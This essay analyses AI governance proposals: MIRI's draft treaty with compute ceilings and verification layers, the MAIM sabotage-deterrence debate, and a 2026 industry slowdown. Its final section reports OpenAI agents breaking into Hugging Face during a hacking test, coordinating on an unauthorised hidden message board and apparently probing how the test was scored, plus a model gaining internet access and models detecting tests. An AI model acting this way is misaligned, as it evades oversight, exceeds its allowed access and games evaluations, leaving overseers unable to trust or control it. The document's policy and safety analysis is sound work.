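A government can send investigators into its own companies, but it needs a rival's agreement to send them into the rival's territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's governance team published in November 2025, is a full draft of a treaty that rivals might agree to. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, whereas Plan A would let models keep improving up to a rising limit.

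MIRI argues for a worldwide halt because it expects developers outside a partial one to catch up. If the United States stopped alone, MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty is an attempt to lower b, the risk from outsiders in the earlier formula.

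### The limits on training, chips and research

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The draft sets these limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
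|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | The developer submits all code and data in advance, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

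The ceiling is about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and one five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest run Epoch AI lists. MIRI set it low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. The technical body could make exceptions, such as for medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations. Existing models could stay in use. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 of them had already exceeded the ceiling, and many have public weights.

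Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a site open to inspectors. They could still own the chips and use them remotely. An appendix to the draft sets deadlines that roughly match how long each cluster would need to reach the training ceiling, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to complete 10^24 operations | Deadline for registration |
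|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty text is stricter and gives states 120 days to register everything. That looks too optimistic for the smallest clusters, for which the appendix estimates two years.

The treaty also restricts research on methods that make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, on methods for spreading training across many sites, and on better AI chips. MIRI assumes that, without such restrictions, the compute needed for a given capability would fall threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the treaty's compute ceiling would match the capability of today's largest run after 5.7 years. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the rate might be sixtyfold for developers catching up with existing models. Limits on chips alone would then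 hardly be worth negotiating, because a run at the ceiling would reach that capability in only a year and a half.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Owners of a registered data centre have to show that it isn't training a forbidden model, preferably without showing inspectors their weights, data or military secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of checks:

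| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Log the chip's work for confidential analysis | Some exist, but not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the owner's declaration | Needs development, but could fit existing chips |
| Analog sensors | Estimate the total work from power use, so that inspectors can check that declared jobs add up to it | Needs development, but could fit existing chips |
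| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect staff who report violations | Usable soon |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the owner's help | In use |

If each layer independently caught half of all violations, one violation in 64 would get past all six. But taps and sensors on registered chips provide no information about unregistered ones, so only the last three layers would apply at a secret site, and one violation in eight would go undetected there.

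The sensors have to be very accurate because the ceiling is so low. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of a month's work at a site with 10,000 H100s. The missing 5% is equivalent to the work of 500 chips, which could complete 10^24 operations in about 23 days.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours a simpler technique, which divides the chips into groups (of 128, for example) and slows the connections between groups. The slowed connections could still carry a model's answers, but not the much larger flow of data that ordinary training needs. Inspectors could set this up with small changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. But it wouldn't be enough to enforce MIRI's ceiling, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in three months.

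*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a way to check the work done on an owner's chips while keeping that work secret. As the chips run, a security feature or network device produces a short code for each piece of data. The code reveals nothing about the data, but if the owner later changes the data, it will no longer match the code. The owner then sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, test whether the work obeyed the rules, and release only the result.

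They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Verification devices outside the chip might take only months to design and install, but features inside the chip would take years, because manufacturers would have to redesign their chips and then replace the old ones.

Each side would also have to trust the checking hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on such hardware, suggest putting two security processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They also suggest that inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, these inspections would find at least one 63% of the time. They would be a poor defence against model theft, for which one compromised device may be enough.

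Governments could start with methods that need no new technology, such as counting chips, installing cameras and stationing inspectors on site. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the treaty would require the owner to switch them off. An agreement signed tomorrow could therefore work, but it would leave many chips idle or give foreign inspectors much more access than companies and armed forces would like.

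### Checking what researchers are doing

Ideas are harder to inspect than data centres. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) called the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Scher returned to the problem in June 2026 with a list of 28 possible checks.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies appear to be the best ways to find a secret project. Scher models the rewards for whistleblowers on those of the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that stops an employee from reporting a violation and offer asylum to the employee's family.

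Foreign inspectors could interview researchers while an official from the researchers' country watched for misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors a right to interview staff. Scher would also fund research into lie detection. Polygraphs haven't proved reliable, but inspectors could use even a weak signal to decide where to look next.

The inspectors could keep permanent auditors at known AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at every American plant. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would need to know that it had read everything, that nobody had tricked it, and that it wasn't sabotaging the check.

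The approved list of training methods is probably the most useful of these ideas against a covert project. A secret laboratory that discovers a better method on a few dozen chips still has to test it at scale, and nearly all the large clusters are under inspection. Inspectors would notice an unfamiliar method in the code, so the laboratory can test it only on the chips it has hidden.

The small number of leading researchers also helps. In a post on how the treaty would deal with cheating, MIRI guesses that progress would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 people stopped. One year's normal progress, which MIRI used to estimate as a threefold gain and now estimates as sixtyfold, would then take three years. Scher expects a criminal ban to cut total effort further, to 1–10% of its former level, but calls this speculative.

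All of this becomes much less useful once AI systems can do the research, since inspectors could then watch all 500 people without learning anything about a secret project. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and suggests limiting models' ability to do AI research before they reach that point.

### States that never sign

A country outside the treaty can weaken it without trying to build superintelligence. MIRI points out that companies in that country could undercut competitors who have to pay for inspections, and that those competitors would lobby their governments not to join. Signatories would also have to pay to monitor the country. A signatory could move forbidden research there, and researchers who lost their jobs at home might move there too.

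MIRI's draft treaty deals with non-signatories mainly by denying them AI chips and the machines that make them. The supply chain is narrow enough for this to work if the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few other countries cooperate. Non-signatories could still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors would monitor that use like any other, and the coalition could forbid it.

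Members would get supervised access to the coalition's computing power, and poorer ones would get help paying for inspections. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services. MIRI expects these incentives to lead most countries with many chips to join, since nearly all of them depend on trade with the United States or China.

The research restrictions would apply within member states, and would also bar their citizens and companies from funding, teaching, equipping or hosting banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who emigrated to continue it would risk arrest, and those who stayed could get paid work on safer projects.

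The treaty provides for escalating enforcement against countries that build anyway. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. If there was credible evidence that a country was working towards superintelligence, a member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. The member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and under what conditions it would stop, and it couldn't annex territory or change the government. The Council would review the attack only afterwards.

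These rules go well beyond those of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has 191 parties and most people regard it as a success, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it. MIRI thinks one superintelligence could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so the same record would count as a failure for an AI treaty. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares the draft treaty to a military alliance between former enemies who face a common threat.

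A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but only after giving up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or making them unusable. A country leaving in order to race would have a strong reason to keep them. MIRI mentions stronger arrangements, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres, but leaves them out of the draft.

### A signatory that cheats

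MIRI expects inspectors to miss some chips and guesses that the total will be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. At the speeds assumed earlier for hidden sites, repeating the largest known training run would take about two years with 10,000 and about 15 days with 500,000. MIRI thinks the number will probably be too low to be a major concern but says this is hard to predict.

If the American or Chinese government hides 50,000 of these chips before the treaty takes effect, it could repeat the largest known run in about five months. If the other government hears of the site, it can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. It can then ask for an inspection, and once the Council agrees, the suspected government has to open the site within 24 hours.

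The procedure is fast enough to interrupt a five-month training run. But the Council acts only by consensus, and the suspected state is a member, so it can veto an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected state no such veto, although no one has ever used the Convention's challenge inspection procedure. A veto would look very suspicious, but an honest government might also use one to protect a military secret.

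The other government would have to rely on its own intelligence and on the inspectors' data, which the treaty entitles it to see in full. It couldn't rely on random searches, because no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. In Parshall's example of a run hidden at about 130 small sites, 40 random visits over two years would have only a 2% chance of finding one of the sites.

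MIRI relies heavily on deterrence. It expects leaders who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to threaten almost anything to stop it, including destroying a rival's data centres, and calls this "verification at gunpoint". In the inspection game, such threats make the penalty P very large. If a government stands to gain 10 by cheating and lose 990 when caught, a 1% chance of detection is enough to deter it.

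That result depends on the threat being believable. If a nuclear-armed government thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that its rival would attack, the expected penalty falls to 99 and the necessary chance of detection rises to about 9%.

False alarms also raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Under the formula from the section on weapons programmes, that chance must exceed f, the chance that inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state, however large the penalty. If f is 5%, deterrence requires a 6% chance of detection even with the full penalty of 990. A government that expects to be attacked whether or not it cheats has little reason to be honest.

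The treaty works much better against a smaller signatory. The United States and China could agree within days to inspect it, and either could punish a refusal at little risk to itself. Only those two governments can block an inspection, and they are also the best able to build a dangerous system in secret.

### A small state that hosts a foreign project

A small country outside the treaty could offer land, electricity and secrecy to an American company that doesn't want to stop. The company couldn't legally export its chips or send its staff, and American investors couldn't fund the project. It would have to smuggle chips, hire people willing to become fugitives, and find money elsewhere. If it smuggled in 10,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months.

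A site of that size probably wouldn't stay secret. Once the United States and China found it, they could offer the host country access to their own computing power and threaten its trade. Most small countries would give in rather than risk their economies for a foreign company.

A determined host would be harder to deal with. Sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, as MIRI acknowledges. Iran's nuclear programme lost many centrifuges to a cyberattack in 2010, and Israel and the United States were still bombing its facilities in 2025. If a training run takes five months, the coalition might have to resort to sabotage before it knew whether sanctions were working.

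The hardest case would be if the American or Chinese government secretly supported the project. That government could supply hidden chips, deny knowing about the project and veto any collective response. The other government could still attack the site alone, but it would be attacking a country that never agreed to tolerate such attacks, and perhaps killing its rival's citizens. The project could end the treaty even if it never built anything dangerous.

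A reader of MIRI's post asked about secret AI development hosted by a Latin American drug cartel, with plenty of money, an interest in new weapons and unemployed AI researchers to recruit. MIRI replied that legal uses would still compete for the chips, that few people have the necessary skills, and that social pressure and the police would discourage most of those people from joining. This reply is fairly persuasive while a dangerous system needs thousands of chips, but *How to Catch a GPU* warns that more groups will be able to break any such agreement as that number falls.

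### Feasibility, cost, abuse and the risk of war

MIRI agrees that governments don't yet want this treaty, but thinks they would if they understood the danger. It suggests working toward the treaty in stages, beginning with declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. Those early stages would be useful even if the later ones never came, but they would also give a government that planned to cheat plenty of time to hide chips.

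If the two leading powers did sign, they would have to keep agreeing for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes the START nuclear treaty as perhaps the closest precedent. The United States and Russia renewed a later treaty in the same series for five years, one month before it was due to expire. Russia then suspended its participation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty.

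Gan's model is also discouraging, since a pause lasts only 31.8 months even when the cost of monitoring is halved. But the pause in that model weakens as chips accumulate, and MIRI's Council could slow that build-up by capping chip production if its members could agree on a cap.

The treaty's economic cost would be very large. Scher contrasted the market for ozone-damaging chemicals, worth about $10 billion when governments banned them, with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion. Annual sales and a company's value aren't directly comparable, but the difference in scale is real. MIRI replies that people could keep using today's models and developing specialised ones, and that no benefit justifies even a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% might reasonably disagree that the treaty is worth its cost, especially if stronger AI would cure diseases sooner.

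The treaty would also give governments lists of AI researchers, control over most advanced chips and new reasons to search people's property. Scher warns that officials could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. MIRI answers that superintelligence would be worse, since it might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for years before the threat was near.

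Military strikes could start a war. MIRI's draft treaty would allow them only as a last resort and has signatories promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. But a government that has just lost a data centre is unlikely to agree that the strike was justified. MIRI's best argument is that countries already attack weapons programmes that frighten them, so written rules might make such attacks rarer and more predictable.

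The treaty may also be too permissive. Some critics of Plan A want chip production dismantled, and the treaty doesn't do this. MIRI kept the chips so that people could go on using safe AI. This would shorten the warning of a breakout, but MIRI is optimistic that strong inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules would make up for it.

### Interpretability during the halt

The draft's list of restricted research doesn't include interpretability, and the last stages of the plan direct the world's effort towards problems such as alignment. Researchers could study any existing model and, within the limits, train new tools to do so. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so 10^22 operations would be enough to retrain a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 billion tokens without needing approval.

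Some work would still need permission. An interpretability finding about how to make models more efficient might count as restricted research, and the technical body would have to decide whether anyone could publish it. An experiment that trained a model in a new way with more than 10^22 operations would also need approval.

The inspectors could also use the results. They are supposed to test models trained below the ceiling and stop any run that shows worrying behaviour, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The inspectors would need tools like the correction that Anthropic's researchers made to the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

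During a successful halt nobody builds a superintelligence, so the risk from the participants' own system (a) is zero whatever interpretability researchers learn. Their work can reduce this risk once the halt ends and an authorised project goes ahead. In the earlier example, with a at 20% and b at 60%, perfect interpretability reduced the total risk by 8 percentage points. If the authorised project is just as dangerous but the treaty has cut b to 10%, perfect interpretability reduces the total risk by 18 points.

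MIRI would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked. It also wants strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project. If Amodei is right that reliable interpretability will take 5 to 10 years, it would arrive well within a halt lasting decades. MIRI thinks even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but wouldn't count on it being enough.

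More time may not solve the problem, because MIRI expects the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake. The halt would prevent anyone from building those systems, so researchers' successes would all be on weaker ones.

One suggestion is for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they think a violator could hide, to find out what a covert project might have achieved. This would also give researchers a stronger system to study. MIRI is undecided. It likens the idea to ordinary security testing, but worries that the authorities would "chase a ghost off of a cliff" by building the dangerous system themselves.

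## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or deterrence by sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty includes rules for attacking another country's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments will make such attacks without a treaty, and that the threat alone can hold everyone back. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

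The argument starts from how a government would see a rival close to superintelligence. If the rival loses control of its system, the system may kill everyone. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to disarm other countries and dictate terms to them. Both outcomes threaten the government's survival, so it will sabotage the project before the rival can finish it. The rival expects this and doesn't try to build superintelligence. This deterrence works without a signed agreement, as long as governments understand the position they are in.

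*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence mainly to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next AI systems. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The paper argues that a developer who tried this at full speed would probably lose control.

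Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They say they are describing how states will behave, not calling for attacks. But the paper is partly advice, since it also recommends that states get better at sabotage and keep their own projects vulnerable to it.

### The ladder of attacks and the nuclear comparison

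The paper arranges the possible attacks by severity:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling cooling or power, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power stations |
| Wider hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening things unrelated to AI |

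A state that starts near the top of this list gives its rival several chances to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, which kept both vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep their AI projects similarly vulnerable by agreeing not to bury or fortify large data centres.

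*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that states explain in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Inspections, some carried out by AI systems, would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The standoff would eventually give way to a slow process, under international supervision, in which AI systems develop more capable AI.

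Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make MAD work and finds that AI sabotage lacks most of them. For example, a missile launch is unmistakable and shows who is attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) replies that these are the wrong tests, because MAD depends on retaliation and MAIM on acting first. It compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

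The reply deals with some of the seven features but strengthens another objection. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a deterrence specialist at the American policy research organisation RAND, says the nuclear peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be permanently ready to strike first.

The threat of sabotage can restrain a secret builder only if it meets four conditions. Rivals must detect the project in time, and the builder must know what would provoke an attack. The attack must set the project back, and it must not provoke more retaliation than the attacker can bear.

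### Seeing the project in time

A large data centre is easy to see, but satellites can't show whether it is serving customers or running a recursion, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI. Spies might be able to find out, since Hendrycks and colleagues think they could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack.

Even good spies may misread what they find. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that governments may watch chips and data centres too closely and miss better algorithms. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold also describes the opposite mistake, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and takes it for a race to superintelligence.

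Researchers also disagree about how much time a rival would have to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the most systematic critique, David Abecassis of MIRI, speaking for himself and not the institute, points out that some people expect a recursion to move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Months might be enough if a government had already chosen its targets, but not if it still had to find the facility.

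*Superintelligence Strategy* says that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but small ones are not easy to detect. A small project would take longer to become dangerous, which would give spies more time, but they would have to know there was something to look for.

### Knowing where the line is

A recursion has no obvious starting point, because AI systems can take over research a little at a time. A rival may never see a step big enough to justify an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence itself to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest.

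Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack destructive enough to US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. The example is only partly reassuring, because full automation of a laboratory's research would be harder to recognise than a national blackout, and experts could argue for months about whether it had happened.

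Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could more easily check whether someone had crossed this line, although people would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. The line would work well against a large data centre, but a small project might never cross it, particularly if its owner spread the chips over many buildings.

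A ban on all undeclared AI sites would also cover the small project, and the project's owner would know exactly when they had broken the ban. But governments would need a register and inspections to enforce it, and these are a large part of what a treaty would provide. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see without inspections.

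### Doing enough damage

Large data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The builder would still have to worry about hackers, disloyal staff and sabotage during construction.

But sabotage can damage a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A similar attack that destroyed 11% of a developer's chips at the start of a five-month training run would extend the run to about 5.6 months. Abecassis has watched players in war games use spying, cyberattacks and even missiles against AI projects, but hasn't yet seen them halt development.

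In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Defenders of deterrence by sabotage answer that the most advanced work happens in a few enormous data centres. Both could be right, because a government that lost its best sites might continue the work more slowly at lesser ones.

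Subtle sabotage could do harm beyond its physical effects. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might be afraid to use the model for military work. Interpretability would help the defender, because a developer that could reliably read its own model could look for the planted behaviour and, if the claim was a bluff, keep using the model.

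A small hidden project is easy to destroy if it occupies one building and the attacker knows the address. If it occupies thirty buildings that each hold a copy of the model, the attacker has to find most of them. The attacker could instead tamper with chips before they leave the factory, without knowing where they will end up. It could also threaten the builder's government with damage elsewhere, which requires knowing who is responsible but not where the chips are.

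### Surviving the response

The most likely targets are in the United States and China, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy review allowed for a nuclear response to some cyberattacks. China might therefore decide that attacking an American data centre was riskier than accepting American dominance.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum preferred deterrence to racing but warned that deterrence would become dangerously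 unstable if projects became resistant to cyberattack, leaving missiles as the only means of sabotage.

Potential victims can also deter attacks by threatening to punish them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another country steals its models or sabotages its AI. This would be a sensible way to deter theft, but it would also weaken the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

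A rough calculation combines the conditions. Assume that a government considers domination by a rival exactly as bad as war. It should attack only if the chance that the attack prevents domination is greater than the chance that it starts a war. The figures here are invented:

| | Large visible data centre | Suspected hidden project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker has the right target | 100% | 30% |
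| Chance that the project would otherwise bring domination | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the attack stops it | 80% | 40% |
| Highest risk of war worth accepting | 40% | 6% |

In this example, the hidden project is as dangerous as the visible one, yet the government should accept much less risk to attack it. Mistakes would also kill more people. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote places so that attacks don't kill civilians, but someone hiding from attack has good reason to choose an ordinary city building.

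### Whether the threat deters or drives projects into hiding

Even an effective attack might not deter anyone. According to Rehman and colleagues, a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose rivals destroy it, so it may as well try. Let V be the value of success, C the cost of the project, and m the chance that sabotage stops it. The state should go ahead if:

(1 − m)V > C

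With m at 90%, the project is still worth attempting if success is worth more than ten times its cost. A government that expects to rule the world, or to escape being ruled, will probably think it is. To deter that government, rivals must add a penalty, P, beyond the loss of the project:

(1 − m)V < C + mP

If V is 100, C is 1 and m is 90%, P has to be more than 10, or ten times the cost of the project. This is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would depend on the top of the ladder, where the threats are to things other than AI.

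Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. The state has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and it may choose safer methods if rivals aim their threats at the riskiest ones. If it ignores every warning and fortifies its sites, everyone else learns what it intends. These are real benefits against a project that rivals can watch. If they don't know the project exists, they can't warn the state about it or notice the state fortifying its sites.

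The threat of sabotage also makes secrecy more valuable. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM agreed that a state could undermine it by dispersing its chips, concealing its progress and threatening all-out retaliation. Rehman and colleagues feared that constant suspicion would lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. That is a fair reply about suspicion, but the threat of sabotage gives developers an additional reason to hide.

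Some of the critics would rather make countries harder to hurt. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep up in the technology and protect their societies against its misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it. These plans might make war less likely, but they do little to stop a secret builder. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry, which would make a covert project harder to distinguish from a cautious one.

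Delaney, who has reviewed the whole debate, gives about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of working as described. The estimate is for a leading American project that China can watch, so MAIM is presumably less likely to work against a hidden one.

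### Why a safe system is still a target

Interpretability can address only one of the two fears behind MAIM. If a state proves to its rivals that its AI system will obey it, they no longer need to worry about an accident, but they still have to worry about what the state will order the system to do. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

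China might, for example, see a 20% chance that the United States will lose control of its AI system and, if it keeps control, a 50% chance that it will use the system to dominate China. The total danger to China would then be 20% + (80% × 50%), or 60%. If perfect interpretability removed the risk of losing control, the total would fall only to 50%, and the chance of American domination would rise from 40% to 50% because the United States would be certain to keep control. China would have nearly as much reason to attack as before.

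*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a country might reassure a rival by guaranteeing that its AI won't threaten other countries' sovereignty or nuclear deterrents. Delaney mentions that the United States could, for example, train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would want to constrain itself so tightly.

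Interpretability could make such a promise easier to believe if Chinese inspectors could examine the model and confirm that the rule was there. They would also have to know that nobody would retrain the model after they left, and that it was the one in use, because a secret second model would make the demonstration worthless.

Interpretability research resembles a covert project, and this resemblance is more dangerous under MAIM because it could provoke an attack. A country that paused to do this research would be safer if it let its rivals see what its AI systems were working on.

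If the standoff held, it would at least delay superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a delay of some years, which might cover the 5 to 10 years that Amodei thought interpretability needed. The six-month delay that Delaney counts as the minimum would be too short.

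## The attempted slowdown of autumn 2026

In the second half of 2026, some American AI companies tried to slow down without a treaty or a threat of sabotage behind them. Their employees asked for help in July, Amodei published a plan in September, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model in November. The companies limited nearly everything they offered because they feared the developers who would not slow down.

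### The July letter and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about the approaching automation of AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic.

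The statement's signatories asked for the option of slowing down later. This was a weaker request than the call to slow down described in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The statement was not binding, and the signatories named no date, limit or warning sign that would trigger a slowdown.

The statement may still have changed what the companies knew about each other, which matters a great deal in a trust dilemma. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it to help make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others do. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that nobody was willing to stop alone. An American executive who reads these comments learns that competitors' staff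 would welcome a deal. But the best-known signatories all worked for American organisations, so the statement was much weaker evidence of what Chinese developers would do.

The same month, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI thought they were isolated, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models with access to a shared message board for months and discovered this only after the break-in.

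This was evidence about a, the risk from the leading developers' own systems in the first section's formula. The most alarming incident of 2026 happened at one of the leaders, whereas Yudkowsky's example has a careful leader and a careless follower. The incident is also discouraging for anyone hoping to inspect other people's projects, because OpenAI missed the message board even though it could inspect its own computers at any time.

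OpenAI then stopped some of its own work twice. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the precautions the company has taken since, including training frontier models without a live internet connection and using a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

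These pauses applied only to OpenAI, which decided for itself when to resume. They were also too short for competitors to gain much, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would stay paused while a rival overtook it.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

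He also explains why he didn't want a pause in 2023, when others called for one. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act in the world, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The same reasoning applies to interpretability, since a pause is most useful when researchers have informative models to study.

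Amodei doesn't propose a halt. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
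3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and taking seriously how hard compliance would be to verify.

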